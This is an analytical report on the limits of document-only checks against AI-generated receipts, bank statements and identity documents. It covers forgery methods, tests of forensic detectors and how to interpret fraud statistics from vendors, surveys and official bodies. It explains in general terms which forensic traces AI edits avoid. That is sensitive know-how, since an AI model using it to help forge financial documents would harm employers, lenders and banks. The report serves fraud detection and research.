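# The limits of document-only checks against AI-generated financial forgeries

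## What document checks test and how AI forges documents

In a document-only check, a person or a program judges whether a document is authentic from the submitted file or image alone. Employers check receipts this way before they reimburse staff, lenders check bank statements and pay stubs, and banks check photographs of identity documents before they open accounts. The issuer (the shop, supplier, bank, employer or state body named as the document's source) usually takes no part. Since 2025, AI tools that produce or alter documents in seconds have made these checks harder, and accountants, researchers and software firms disagree about how much examining the document more closely can still help.

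A company can approve an expense claim on the basis of a receipt image alone. Suppose an employee pays for a $90 client lunch with her own card and uploads a photo of the receipt to the company's expense system. Software extracts the restaurant's name, the date and the total, then checks whether the claim follows company rules, such as the limit for meals, and whether anyone has claimed the same receipt before. If the total is small enough, the system approves the claim automatically. If it is larger, a manager opens the image, sees a plausible receipt and approves the claim. Payroll then adds $90 to her next pay. Nobody calls the restaurant or looks at her card statement. If she had used a company card, the bank would have sent her employer its own record of the transaction to compare with the receipt.

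An employee can be reimbursed through the same steps for a lunch that never happened, which is the example the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) uses to explain the fraud. AI-generated fake receipts average roughly $100, against $182 for fakes made from templates, according to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*. Those averages come from AppZen, which sells expense-checking software, and cover only the fakes it flagged. PYMNTS suggests that claimants keep the amounts small to stay under automatic-approval limits.

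A later audit may not catch the payment either. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the American standard on audit evidence, an auditor does not need to be an expert in document authentication. The auditor has to change the planned procedures only when something suggests a document may be false or altered. The standard also treats originals as more reliable than digitised copies, such as an uploaded photograph of a receipt.

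### Three questions about one receipt

The employer in this example could check whether the receipt looks right and adds up, whether it carries proof that the restaurant issued it, or whether a source outside the employee's control confirms that she bought the lunch.

Most checks examine a document's appearance and arithmetic. ICAEW's *Expenses fraud* (2025), guidance from the English chartered accountants' institute, advises reviewers to look for the usual dates, VAT numbers and store numbers, and to distrust a receipt that looks too perfect, because AI tends to spread creases and wear evenly. Content-based detectors are software that does similar checks, searching a document's pixels, text or file structure for signs of forgery.

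To provide proof of origin, an issuer can attach a digital signature, a code computed with a secret key that only the issuer holds. The code should stop matching if anyone later changes the signed content. A photograph of an ordinary paper receipt has no such signature. Outside confirmation, or out-of-band verification, checks a document against a source that the person submitting it does not control, such as a transaction record that comes straight from the bank.

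The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, require the strongest grade of identity evidence to carry the issuing source's digital signature. They separately require a person's details to be checked against an authoritative or credible source, even at the lowest of the three assurance levels. Under these rules, an identity document that merely looks right is therefore never enough.

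A competent forgery of a lunch receipt looks right and adds up, just as a real one does. If the two files share every feature that a checker can examine, further examination cannot tell them apart, because the evidence that a payment was made is in the records of the restaurant and the bank. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026), a study of the risks from image generators, therefore advises organisations to verify the issuer and the underlying record through an authenticated channel, and not to accept a logo, seal or reference number as proof of its own authenticity. Checking whether several documents agree has the same weakness. In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing names and account numbers can expose a careless forger but cannot establish that the documents came from the bank.

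Some frauds need no forged document. A supplier can submit one legitimate invoice several times, and a shell company can send real invoices for work that nobody did. *Fake Invoices and Receipts in Accounting* (Thornton, Aljuaid and colleagues) lists both among the established methods. A shell company could also sign its invoices, and the signatures would be valid, because proof of origin establishes only who issued a document, not whether the debt is real.

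Companies still rely on a document's appearance because it is cheap to check. Asking restaurants to confirm every $90 lunch receipt could cost more than the fraud does, and some issuers have no service for confirming documents.

### What changed in 2025

Fake receipts long predate AI. In *Faking Receipts with AI* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier recalls that decades ago they required special paper and printers, and that a British company advertised its services to people hiding affairs. Once shops printed receipts by computer, forgers needed some artistic skill instead. Employees altered amounts and dates with image editors, word processors or cut and paste. Thornton and colleagues, who work at Newcastle University and the accounting-software company Sage, write that these older forgeries were limited by the forger's skill, the time each fake took, and the difficulty of producing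 convincing fakes in large numbers.

People without the skill to forge documents used receipt-template websites or paid an online vendor. *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026) reports that AI has since overtaken template websites as the leading method.

In March 2025 OpenAI released a new image generator for its GPT-4o model that could draw photorealistic pictures with legible text, which matters for forging receipts because they are mostly text. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new image model makes document forgery much easier*, work that had taken an expert hours now took anyone seconds. Forgery also became cheaper. In *AIForge-Doc*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) paid about one cent for each altered number and waited less than a second. They rejected five of the seven image models they considered, mostly because the models garbled the text or drew the wrong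 digits.

Accountants disagree about whether this is a new problem. Ian Pay, head of data analytics and tech at ICAEW, said in November 2025 that AI receipts were still fairly easy to spot and that none had yet genuinely fooled him. But PYMNTS's *Phony AI-Created Receipts Become Real Problem for Businesses* reports that an executive at SAP Concur, which sells expense software, was telling customers, "Do not trust your eyes". Neither remark is strong evidence, because Concur has a product to sell and a reviewer cannot count the fakes he mistook for real receipts.

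The argument from volume is stronger. A check that catches 90% of fakes lets through 10 when people submit 100 and 1,000 when they submit 10,000. The Decoder expected the greatest strain where organisations check only briefly, as with small compensation claims and rental payment histories. People lied about lunch expenses before AI, but forging took work, which limited the number of good fakes that visual inspection had to catch.

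### Whole images, single fields and native PDF edits

A forger may have an image model draw the whole document. *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collected 935 such receipts from 159 categories of merchant. Because these receipts are not edited versions of an original, a detector that searches for pasted patches or seams has nothing to find. Some of the receipts were blurred at the top and sharp below, and some gave an address in "Anytown, USA". The most useful sign of forgery was faulty arithmetic: subtotals did not equal the sum of the items, or the tax did not match the stated rate. The researchers had asked for correct totals, but an image model draws digits as shapes and does not calculate with them. These errors are not inherent to drawing a whole receipt, so they may become rarer as models improve.

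Generators also leave faint statistical patterns in the pixels, but on documents these patterns are patchy. Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, ran detectors on 25 overlapping or neighbouring crops of each image and found that the scores varied more across a generated document than across a generated photograph. The detectors got more signal from dense text and little from blank paper. Many detectors examine only the centre of an image, so the result can depend on what is printed there. The generator may also attach metadata that identifies the image as AI-made, but the metadata does not always reach the checker.

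Inpainting starts from a real photograph and uses an image model to replace one region, such as the total. The paper, the lighting and the restaurant remain genuine. In the 4,061 forgeries that Wu and colleagues made, the altered field covered a median of 0.9% of the image.

Older methods of editing document images left recognisable marks. *Leveraging Contrastive Learning for a Similarity-Guided Tampered Document Data Generation Pipeline* (2026) lists the usual operations, including copying text within an image, pasting it from another image, and covering it with a patch of background. When software imitates these edits, the moved text often differs from its surroundings in font or in noise, the fine grain that a camera or scanner adds. Manual edits can also leave repeated patterns and irregular compression. An image model instead fills the region with new pixels that match the surrounding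 font and background, which removes the sharp edges that many tampering detectors rely on. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on identity documents, notes that local noise may still differ. A changed total on a receipt may also disagree with the items above it, although a changed date usually contradicts nothing else on the receipt.

In a native PDF edit, the forger changes the text inside the file rather than a picture of the page. A bank statement downloaded as a PDF stores text, fonts and positions, and the viewer's software draws the altered text as sharply as the rest, so there is no camera noise to compare and no edge to find. Ren and colleagues had AI coding agents put fictitious applicants' names, addresses and account numbers into genuine financial PDFs while keeping the issuers' fonts and layout. Three experienced loan reviewers examined the files,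 and none of the visual oddities they reported came from an edit. Their well-founded suspicions all came from mismatched identifiers, such as two versions of an account number in one statement.

Editing a PDF may change how the file is constructed. *TrustPaper for forged PDF with Issuer Fingerprints* (El Jakani, Rhazi and colleagues, 2026) compares a submitted PDF with genuine files from the same issuer. Warning signs include an unfamiliar program named in the metadata, a modification date where the issuer never writes one, a font the issuer doesn't use, and an extra saved revision. The text stored in a file can also differ from the text on the screen. *Multilayer Forensic Tampering Detection* (Millet, Valade and colleagues, 2026) describes a falsified sick note that stored one doctor's name but displayed another.

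These signs are not always present. The tool that El Jakani and colleagues built flagged none of 60 forgeries whose edits kept to the issuer's normal file structure. They say that its "authentic" verdict means the file is consistent with the issuer's genuine files, not that it is proven genuine. Unmodified files can also look suspicious. Millet and colleagues report that their system rated an unmodified letter a "Moderate" risk, mainly because it lacked a metadata field that many legitimate programs never write.

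Scam.ai, which develops document-fraud detection products, has a stake in several of these findings. Its employees wrote the loan-reviewer study, and the corresponding author for the two datasets of forged images also works there.

### Detection rates, false alarms and AUC

A checker can err by accepting a forgery or rejecting a genuine document. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, measured both errors among lay people who looked at images of receipts. The table scales its results to 100 forged and 100 genuine receipts and leaves out trials in which the participant gave no decision.

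| | Flagged as forged | Accepted as genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forged receipts | 71 | 29 |
| 100 genuine receipts | 51 | 49 |

The detection rate is the share of forgeries that the checker flags, here 71%. The false-positive rate is the share of genuine documents that the checker wrongly flags, here 51%. The 71% is less impressive given that these people also flagged half of the real receipts. A coin toss would have flagged about 50 in each row.

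Software usually gives each document a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which it treats a document as suspicious. Lowering the threshold catches more forgeries but also flags more honest claimants. AI models that return a verdict can also differ in this trade-off. Of the five that Zhang and colleagues tested on receipts, Grok 4 caught nearly every AI-generated receipt but also flagged 90.3% of the genuine ones. Llama 4 Scout flagged the smallest share of genuine receipts but missed 89% of the fakes.

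Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds with the area under the curve (AUC). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes. The AUC is also the chance that the detector scores a random forgery as more suspicious than a random genuine item, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For example, 100 forged and 100 genuine receipts form 10,000 pairs of one forged and one genuine receipt, so an AUC of 0.87 means that the forgery gets the higher score in about 8,700 pairs.

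Fu and colleagues tested a detector called DDA that had an AUC of 0.87 on photographed documents. That score may overstate how well the detector would work in use, because a company works at one threshold and can tolerate few false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the genuine documents, DDA caught 59.4% of the AI-generated ones. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reports a similar figure for images in general at a stricter setting, with 58% of fakes caught at a false-positive rate of 1%.

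Some laboratory tests also use equal numbers of forged and genuine items for convenience, but the proportion of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, the share of all submitted documents that are forgeries. Other studies contain no genuine documents. Ren and colleagues gave their reviewers only altered files, so their results cannot show how often those reviewers would have rejected an honest applicant.

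## Fraud counts, surveys and official statistics

The share of all receipts that are AI-made is unknown. The figure that journalists quote most often, from AppZen, is the AI-made share of the fake receipts its software caught. That share was 0% in March 2025. By September it was about 14%, according to Criddle's Financial Times article *New image-generating AIs are being used for fake expense reports* (2025). By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%.

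AppZen also reported that its software caught 1,471 AI-made receipts over 12 months, according to Thrift's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Drive Most Expense Fraud* (2026), an article for a bookkeeping-software firm. The receipts came from 745 employees at 174 companies and totalled $148,143, or about $101 per receipt and two receipts per employee. The median receipt was for only $32, so a few large claims pulled the average up. One telecom employee in Australia claimed $12,900 on 11 receipts, nearly 9% of the total value. One of the ten largest companies in the United States accounted for 340 receipts, almost a quarter of the total, from 142 employees in 22 countries.

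CTMfile's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* quotes Kunal Verma, AppZen's co-founder and chief technology officer, as saying that fake receipts "still represent an extremely small percentage of all receipts" that employees submit, although he calls the speed of the shift to AI-generated fakes dramatic. AI can quickly come to produce most fake receipts even while fake receipts remain rare.

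Several publications have applied AppZen's percentages too broadly. PYMNTS's headline gives 71% as a share of expense fraud, and Hogan Lovells, a law firm, describes the earlier 14% as a share of all fraudulent expense claims. But expense fraud also includes schemes that need no fake receipt, such as claiming a private purchase as a business expense. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, a study of fraud cases by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), lists this as one type of expense fraud.

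Thrift cites another estimate, from an unnamed study, that AI-generated documents account for roughly $175 million of a $3.5 billion exposure to expense and travel fraud, or 5%. That is a share of money at risk, while the 71% figure is a share of flagged receipts. Neither is the probability that a particular receipt is fake.

### A change of method or a rise in fraud

A growing AI share does not mean fraud is growing. The receipt counts in the table below are invented, but each of the last three rows ends at AppZen's figure of about 71%.

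| | Template fakes | AI fakes | All flagged fakes | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0% |
| Forgers only change tools | 29 | 71 | 100 | 71% |
| AI fakes come on top of the old ones | 100 | 245 | 345 | 71% |
| Fraud falls overall | 10 | 24 | 34 | 71% |

AppZen's percentages are consistent with all three outcomes. They are good evidence that forgers have changed their method, as is Thrift's report that template fakes fell from between 95% and 100% of flagged fakes to 29% in about a year. To show that fraud had risen, AppZen would need to publish the total number of fakes it caught in each period and the number of receipts it checked. The count of 1,471 AI fakes does not supply these figures, because it covers a whole year while the 70.8% share is for mid-May.

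Forgery was common before AI was widely used for it. According to an AppZen webinar page, the four leading fake-receipt websites produced more than 3.5 million receipts in six months. Many of those may never have reached an employer, and the figure doesn't show who made them or why. Still, it is more than 2,000 times the number of AI-made receipts that AppZen caught in a year, so the smaller number is hard to treat as a measure of how much forgery occurs.

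The detector may also have changed during the period. AppZen's undated page *AI-generated fake receipts* describes the company's new capabilities as "still evolving" and lists approaches it was developing for AI images, such as reading their metadata and looking for amounts that do not add up. Each improvement would raise the count of AI fakes even if employees kept submitting the same number. It could also reclassify as AI-made some fakes that the software had previously caught without recognising that AI made them.

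This matters more for the rise in the series than for its starting point. Fox Business' *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts* reports AppZen's statement that employees submitted no AI receipts in 2024. AppZen could know only that it had found none. But a figure at or near zero is plausible for March 2025, because OpenAI released its GPT-4o image generator only that month. The jump from 14% to 70.8% took eight months, and AppZen's figures do not show how much of it came from better software.

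Fraud rates for identity documents have a similar weakness. A firm that checks passports or driving licences sees every document its clients' customers submit, so it can at least divide its alarms by the right total. Suppose 100 of 10,000 documents are forged. A detector that catches 60 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones raises 555 alarms, an apparent fraud rate of 5.6%. A better detector that catches 90 and wrongly flags 1% raises 189 alarms, a rate of 1.9%. Switching to the better detector therefore cuts the apparent rate by two-thirds, even though the number of forgeries is the same. This makes a published rate hard to interpret unless the firm states how it confirmed its alarms and whether it changed its software.

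The fakes that AppZen caught may not resemble the ones it missed, because software that looks for AI metadata and bad arithmetic will find careless forgeries more easily than careful ones. Verma and PYMNTS both think claimants keep the amounts small on purpose. That is a reasonable guess about some of them, but a $32 median is also roughly what one would expect if people were faking ordinary lunches and taxi rides.

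AppZen acknowledges that some employees use AI to recreate receipts they have lost, so not every flagged receipt involves theft. The $148,143 is the amount claimed on the fake receipts, and the companies' actual loss could be higher or lower.

AppZen's country rankings are hard to interpret without the total number of receipts processed in each country. CTMfile lists India first by number of fake receipts, and the United States first and Australia second by value. AppZen's customers may process more receipts in India than elsewhere. The Australian total includes the telecom employee's $12,900, so one person could have moved the country several places up the list.

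### What employees admit

Surveys can uncover fakes that no detector caught by asking the people who made them. Emburse, which sells expense software, commissioned the most widely reported one. Atomik Research questioned 1,000 professional workers in the United States and 1,000 in Britain online between 5 and 8 May 2026. Emburse's *AI-Generated Receipts Are Here. Expense Controls Need to Catch Up* (2026) reports that 34% of them admitted having used AI to generate a fake receipt for a business expense, with rates of 40% in the United States and 29% in Britain.

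Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI* (2026) breaks down the American figure by type of fake. Some 19% had invented a purchase, 15% had inflated the price of something they bought, and 6% had replaced a lost receipt for a genuine purchase. These add up to 40%, so they appear to be shares of all the Americans surveyed. PYMNTS and Thrift present them as shares of those who admitted faking a receipt, which would leave 60% of that group unexplained. If they are shares of everyone surveyed, about one in seven of the Americans who faked a receipt were trying to recover money they had actually spent.

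Emburse's descriptions of the answers vary. Its American press release says the 19% had used AI "to completely fabricate a purchase". Its longer article says they had received more money than they spent, which would also be true of the people who inflated a price. Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees Admit to Using AI* says the 29% used AI to "generate or manipulate" receipts to top up their salaries. That wording adds a motive and covers edits as well as new receipts. Someone who had used AI to sharpen a blurred photograph of a real receipt might say yes to "manipulate" and no to "fake", so the exact question could change the result considerably.

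The survey's answers may also be unreliable. According to the American press release, 9% of respondents had built their own AI tools for generating fake receipts. That is surprisingly high for ordinary professional workers, and it suggests that some people answered carelessly or took the question loosely. Others may have falsely denied misconduct, since admitting it could get them fired. Emburse's margin of error of three percentage points accounts only for chance in who took part, not for false answers.

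Perk, a rival that sells travel and expense software, published a survey in the same month. Censuswide asked 8,000 employees in Britain, the United States, Germany, France and Spain who travel for work at least twice a year and whose companies have 250 or more staff. Perk's *1 in 5 employees regularly misrepresent expenses* (2026) reports that 40% had submitted an AI-generated receipt at least once and 8% did so regularly. Emburse also found 40%, but its figure is for American professionals, so the two are not directly comparable.

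The two surveys also show how much the choice of question affects the headline. In Britain, 29% of Emburse's respondents admitted having used AI to fake a receipt at some time, while 5% of Perk's said they did so regularly, so the two figures are compatible. Perk put its 8% figure in its headline, whereas Emburse led with the 40% for the United States, which CPA Practice Advisor reported under the title *Report Suggests 40% of Workers Have Used AI*.

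The surveys are harder to reconcile with AppZen's count. AppZen found 745 employees at 174 companies, or about four per company, and some of those companies are very large. If a third of staff had used AI to fake a receipt, a firm with 1,000 people claiming expenses would have more than 300 employees who had done so. We should expect some difference, because AppZen counted one year and the surveys asked about any time in the past. Even so, either the software misses most AI-made receipts or the surveys greatly exaggerate how many people submit them, and quite possibly both. The figures these companies have published aren't enough to tell which.

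Comparing Emburse's 2024 and 2026 surveys gives a rough test of whether dishonesty itself has increased. In 2026, 27% of American respondents admitted claiming a personal purchase as a business expense because of their finances, about three points more than in 2024. The share who had considered it but held back rose by 11 points to 20%. A different polling firm, YouGov, ran the earlier survey and sampled full-time employees aged 18 to 64, so a change of three points could easily be noise. UTS's *Can you spot a financial fake* (2025) also cites a 2024 survey in which 24% of employees admitted expense fraud, before AI made fake receipts easy to produce. Expense fraud was already common, and these surveys give little sign that it has surged along with AI fakes.

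### Income documents and invoices

Much of the public evidence on the documents that lenders examine consists of statements by people in the business. In August 2026 Richard Atkinson, head of fraud and identity at the credit bureau Experian in Australia and New Zealand, said that identifying AI-made payslips, bank statements and other income documents by manual review was "nearing on impossible". Atkinson was talking only about people reading documents, but the headline of Tchetchenian's *Experian's fraud chief says AI documents 'near impossible' to detect* (2026) leaves out "manual review". Experian sells fraud-detection services, so it has a reason to stress what unaided staff cannot do.

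Atkinson also said that the rise in the quality of the forgeries closely tracked the release of Google's Nano Banana Pro image model in November 2025, and that mortgages and vehicle loans were the most exposed. Monthly counts of confirmed forgeries before and after the release could support that link. They would need careful interpretation, because investigators who have just read about a powerful new image model are likely to look harder for forgeries made with it and to attribute the forgeries they find to it.

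The day before the interview appeared, AUSTRAC, Australia's financial-crime agency, announced the results of an operation against mortgage fraud. Its analysts examined data from ten major banks and identified potentially hundreds of millions of dollars in suspect lending, largely for property in Sydney. Unlike Experian, AUSTRAC doesn't sell a detector, so it has no such commercial interest, but its findings cover suspected fraud in general. Borrowers and brokers can falsify income documents with ordinary editing software, so the total doesn't show how much of the suspect lending depended on AI.

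A popular figure about invoices causes the same confusion. In 2025 Ramp, a financial-technology company, reported flagging more than $1 million in fraudulent invoices in 90 days, and journalists have repeatedly placed this beside AppZen's count of AI receipts. ICAEW cites both in an article that describes AI-made expenses as "costing firms millions". But PYMNTS reports that the 90 days followed the launch of Ramp's own AI-powered payment tool. The fraudulent invoices were detected with AI but may not have been made with it. Fox Business lists fake vendors and changed bank details among the attacks that Ramp says its customers face, neither of which requires an image generator. A flagged invoice also causes no loss if the company stops the payment.

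SAP Concur has reported running more than 80 million compliance checks a month. This figure measures how much work its software does. Estimating how common false receipts are would also require knowing how many of those checks involved receipts and how many of the receipts turned out to be false.

A survey for Yooz, which sells invoice-processing software, produced an even less useful number. Lagonsin's *AI fraud fears rise as payment scams hit finance teams* (2026) reports that 70% of the 750 American finance staff surveyed either knew of an attempted payment fraud against their employer within the previous two years "or could not rule one out". An honest accountant at almost any company could not rule one out, so the figure doesn't show how many knew of an attempt. The 48% who put AI threats among their biggest emerging worries were reporting fears, which headlines about AppZen and Emburse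 may have influenced.

Another result from the Yooz survey is more informative, though Yooz uses it to promote AI. Finance teams that used AI detected fraud attempts at a rate of 63%, against 30% for teams that did not. The AI tools may have found attempts that the other teams missed, or raised more false alarms. Companies that criminals often target may also be quicker to buy the tools. The number of frauds a company reports may therefore depend partly on how it looks for them, and recorded fraud could rise across the economy simply because more companies bought detectors.

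### Counts from bodies that sell no detector

The ACFE trains and certifies fraud examiners, so it has an interest in the subject, but it doesn't sell receipt-scanning software. Its 2026 study covers 2,402 cases of fraud by employees, managers and owners against their own organisations. Expense-reimbursement schemes appear in 306 of them, or 13%, with a median loss of $36,000. The AI receipts that AppZen caught at 174 companies in a year would therefore equal about four median expense schemes in value. This comparison makes AppZen's total look a little smaller than it should, because the ACFE's cases were serious enough for an examiner to investigate, and small claims such as a few $32 lunches seldom are.

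Fraudsters created false physical documents in 39% of the ACFE's cases and altered physical documents in 33%. They created false electronic documents or files in 28% and altered electronic ones in 28%. Some cases fall into several of these groups. The study has no separate category for documents made with AI. An AI-made receipt could count as a created electronic document, or as a physical one if the employee printed it.

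Even with such a category, this edition would have come too early to show much. It covers cases that examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and expense schemes typically ran for 18 months before detection. An 18-month scheme detected in September 2025 would have begun around March 2024, a year before OpenAI released the GPT-4o image generator. Most of the expense frauds in the study probably started with older tools, although employees could have switched partway through.

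The study does not show fraud cases becoming more expensive, either. The median loss fell from $145,000 in the 2024 edition to $104,000 in 2026. The number of cases rose from 1,921 to 2,402, but the ACFE relies on examiners to submit them, so the rise may only mean that more examiners took part. Mason Wilder, the association's research director, nonetheless thinks forging has become much easier. TechFinitive's *Real vs fake receipts* quotes him as saying there is "zero barrier for entry". This is an expert's opinion about how easy forgery is, and the case data cannot yet show how many people are doing it.

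Tips exposed 43% of the ACFE's fraud cases, while document examination was the first method of detection in about 5%. Many organisations may never have examined documents in these cases, so the 5% figure does not mean that the method fails 95% of the time. Tips can expose a fraud however convincing the forged receipt looks, because they come from people who know or suspect what is happening.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first to include AI in the bureau's annual cybercrime statistics. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, with reported losses of $20.877 billion. It labeled 22,364 of the complaints (2.2%) "AI Related", and these accounted for $893 million of the reported losses (4.3%).

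The label covers complaints that mentioned AI, according to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, so it depends on what victims noticed and chose to mention. It misses victims who never realised that a document or voice was synthetic. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that the FBI has said the totals could be too low. Victims can also wrongly blame AI for an ordinary fake.

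Very little of the $893 million can be assigned to forged financial documents. According to iTnews's breakdown, investment scams account for $632 million, which leaves about $261 million for every other use of AI, including cloned voices and fake romantic partners. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) notes that the FBI names identification documents among the things scammers generate, but the FBI's tables of crime types have no row for forged receipts, bank statements or identity cards. If a bank opened an account for someone with an AI-made passport and later filed a complaint, the case might appear under identity theft. An employer that never noticed a false receipt would have nothing to report.

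British fraud totals are just as broad. The law firm Hogan Lovells cites figures from UK Finance, the banking trade body, showing losses of £629.3 million in the first half of 2025 and a 17% rise in the volume of fraud over a year. The loss figure covers fraud across the country, whatever tools the criminals used, and doesn't separate out AI-made documents. Stolen card details or telephone scams could explain the rise. Hogan Lovells puts these figures directly after AppZen's 14%, which makes them look like two measurements of one trend.

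An employer could estimate its own base rate by taking a random sample of claims, including the small ones its system approves automatically, and confirming each with the bank or the merchant, however convincing the receipt looked. If 5 claims out of 1,000 proved false, the true rate would probably lie between about 0.2% and 1.2%. Thrift recommends randomly auditing perhaps 10% of small claims, mainly to deter cheats. The same audits would also count fakes that no detector had flagged, provided the auditors did not rely on the receipts. They would not show which false receipts came from AI, but an employer deciding how much to spend on checks mostly needs to know how many claims are false.

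## Laboratory tests of existing detectors

In a laboratory, researchers can measure how many fakes a detector misses, because they know which images are genuine. In 2026 several groups tested existing detectors on receipts, forms and other text-heavy images. Most of these tests were zero-shot, meaning that the researchers used each detector as published, without training it further on these documents.

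### How pixel forensics works

A camera's sensor noise, together with the processing and compression done by its software, leaves a faint pattern across a digital photograph. In *TruFor*, Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to extract this pattern, using only real images. The pattern should be regular in an unaltered photograph. A part pasted in from another photograph has its own pattern, and the mismatch can reveal the edit even when nothing looks wrong.

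TruFor combines this "fingerprint" with the visible image and scores each pixel for signs of tampering. To reduce false alarms, Guillaro and colleagues also designed it to estimate how reliable those scores are. It then gives the whole image a single score.

Tampering leaves fewer visible clues in documents. Most of a page has the same background colour and neighbouring words usually share a font, so a digit copied from one line to another can match perfectly. *Towards Robust Tampered Text Detection in Document Image* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) therefore presents a detector that examines compression as well as appearance. When a phone saves a photograph as a JPEG, it divides the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rounds off the detail in each one, which leaves a faint grid. A pasted digit can interrupt that grid because it comes from a different position or a different file.

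Qu and colleagues named their detector DTD and their dataset of 170,000 altered documents DocTamper. Later researchers also use "DocTamper" for the detector. The dataset contains only older kinds of edits, such as copied and pasted text.

An image model that redraws the total on a receipt may leave none of these traces. It generates the digits rather than copying them, so the page contains no duplicated region and no pasted piece with its own compression history. Wu and colleagues add that the noise in the new pixels closely matches the noise around them, though small differences may remain.

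### Forgeries of a single field

In February 2026 Wu and colleagues tested three detectors on 812 genuine documents and on 812 forgeries from AIForge-Doc, their set of single-field edits. TruFor had an AUC of 0.751 and DocTamper 0.563. GPT-4o, a general AI model they asked to look for altered numbers, had an AUC of 0.509, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

TruFor classified 73% of the images correctly at the threshold that worked best on them. A company has to choose its threshold before it knows which images are forged, so it would probably do a little worse.

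Wu and colleagues contrast these scores with an AUC of 0.96 for TruFor on NIST16, an older set of manipulated photographs, and 0.98 for DocTamper on its own kind of test images. Neither comparison isolates the effect of AI. As they acknowledge, NIST16 consists of natural photographs, so TruFor might have done worse on receipts however the forger had edited them. The 0.98 is hard to trace, because Qu and colleagues do not list AUC among the measures for judging their detector. One measure they do list is the overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the area the detector marks and the area that was altered, and by that measure DocTamper fell from 0.71 to 0.020.

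The file format, as well as the AI edits, may have lowered DocTamper's score. Wu and colleagues left out another detector, CAT-Net, because it traces JPEG compression, which their PNG images do not use. But DocTamper also relies partly on JPEG compression and takes the compression settings as one of its inputs.

The choice of fields made the test harder for GPT-4o. At least 1,388 of the 4,061 forgeries, about a third, changed a telephone number or part of a shop's address. Such a change contradicts nothing else on the receipt, so a model that reasons about the content has little evidence of forgery. The test also used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and newer models may do better.

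TruFor's performance varied with the image model that made the edit. Its AUC was 0.778 on forgeries from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.521 on those from Ideogram v2. The Ideogram figure is based on only 85 forgeries, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.60, but even 0.60 is clearly worse than the Gemini result. The overall AUC of 0.751 doesn't show this difference because Gemini made about 90% of the set.

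Wu and colleagues inspected every forgery and kept only the legible and realistic ones. This reasonably imitates a careful forger, but careless fakes would probably be easier to catch.

Wu and colleagues had rejected OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, but image models improved quickly after this test. In April 2026 a second dataset, *AIForge-Doc v2*, followed with 3,066 forgeries made with OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2. The researchers showed people pairs of images, one genuine and one forged, and people correctly picked the fake in 50.1% of 365 votes. The margin of error is about five percentage points, so the participants may have been slightly better than chance at spotting the fakes, but not by enough to be useful.

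AUC also measures performance at choosing between one forged and one genuine item, so the detectors' scores can be compared with the human result. TruFor scored 0.599, DocTamper 0.585, and GPT-Image-2, tested on its own forgeries, 0.532. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports that GPT-Image-2 classified nearly 85% of the fakes as genuine and performed worse with more detailed instructions because it then produced false explanations for its answers.

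As a control in the second study, the researchers also ran TruFor and DocTamper on conventional splices, in which someone has pasted in a piece of image from elsewhere. The table gives the AUC of both detectors on each kind of forgery.

| | Conventional splices | AIForge-Doc v1 | AIForge-Doc v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.962 | 0.751 | 0.599 |
| DocTamper | 0.852 | 0.563 | 0.585 |

Both detectors did well on the splices, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain their low scores on AI edits. This control also supports the idea that image models leave fewer of the traces these detectors look for, and the support is stronger if the spliced images otherwise resembled the forged receipts and forms. TruFor's score fell from 0.751 to 0.599 between the two datasets, possibly because GPT-Image-2 leaves fainter traces than the earlier models, although the documents may have differed too.

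Scam AI, the detection company that publishes both datasets, also offers to train custom models on a customer's own types of document, so it benefits if buyers conclude that free detectors do not work. But it makes the datasets available to other researchers, who can rerun the same public detectors and check the scores.

### From pixel scores to a useful warning

On the first AIForge-Doc set, TruFor was much better at distinguishing altered pixels from unaltered ones (AUC 0.916) than forged images from genuine ones (AUC 0.751). It usually gave the altered digits higher scores than the rest of the receipt, but often could not tell whether the receipt was a forgery.

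Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *DocForge-Bench*, investigated a similar gap in 14 detectors on eight sets of forged documents. Three of the authors, including the corresponding author, work at Scam AI. The team measured how accurately each detector marked the altered area using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the detector marks most of the altered pixels and few genuine ones. They counted a detector as reliable if its F1 was at least 0.3 on six of the eight datasets, but no detector met even this low standard. The highest average F1 was 0.34, reached by both TruFor and CAFTB-Net, the latter built for documents.

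Many of the same detectors had a pixel AUC of 0.76 or more. Both results can be true. For example, a forger might alter 2,700 pixels in a receipt image of 1,000,000, or 0.27%.

1. The detector gives the genuine pixels scores between 0.01 and 0.07, and the altered pixels scores between 0.08 and 0.12.
2. Every altered pixel therefore has a higher score than every genuine one, so the AUC is a perfect 1.
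3. The software marks only pixels that score at least 0.5, a common default. No pixel reaches it, so the detector marks nothing and its F1 is 0.
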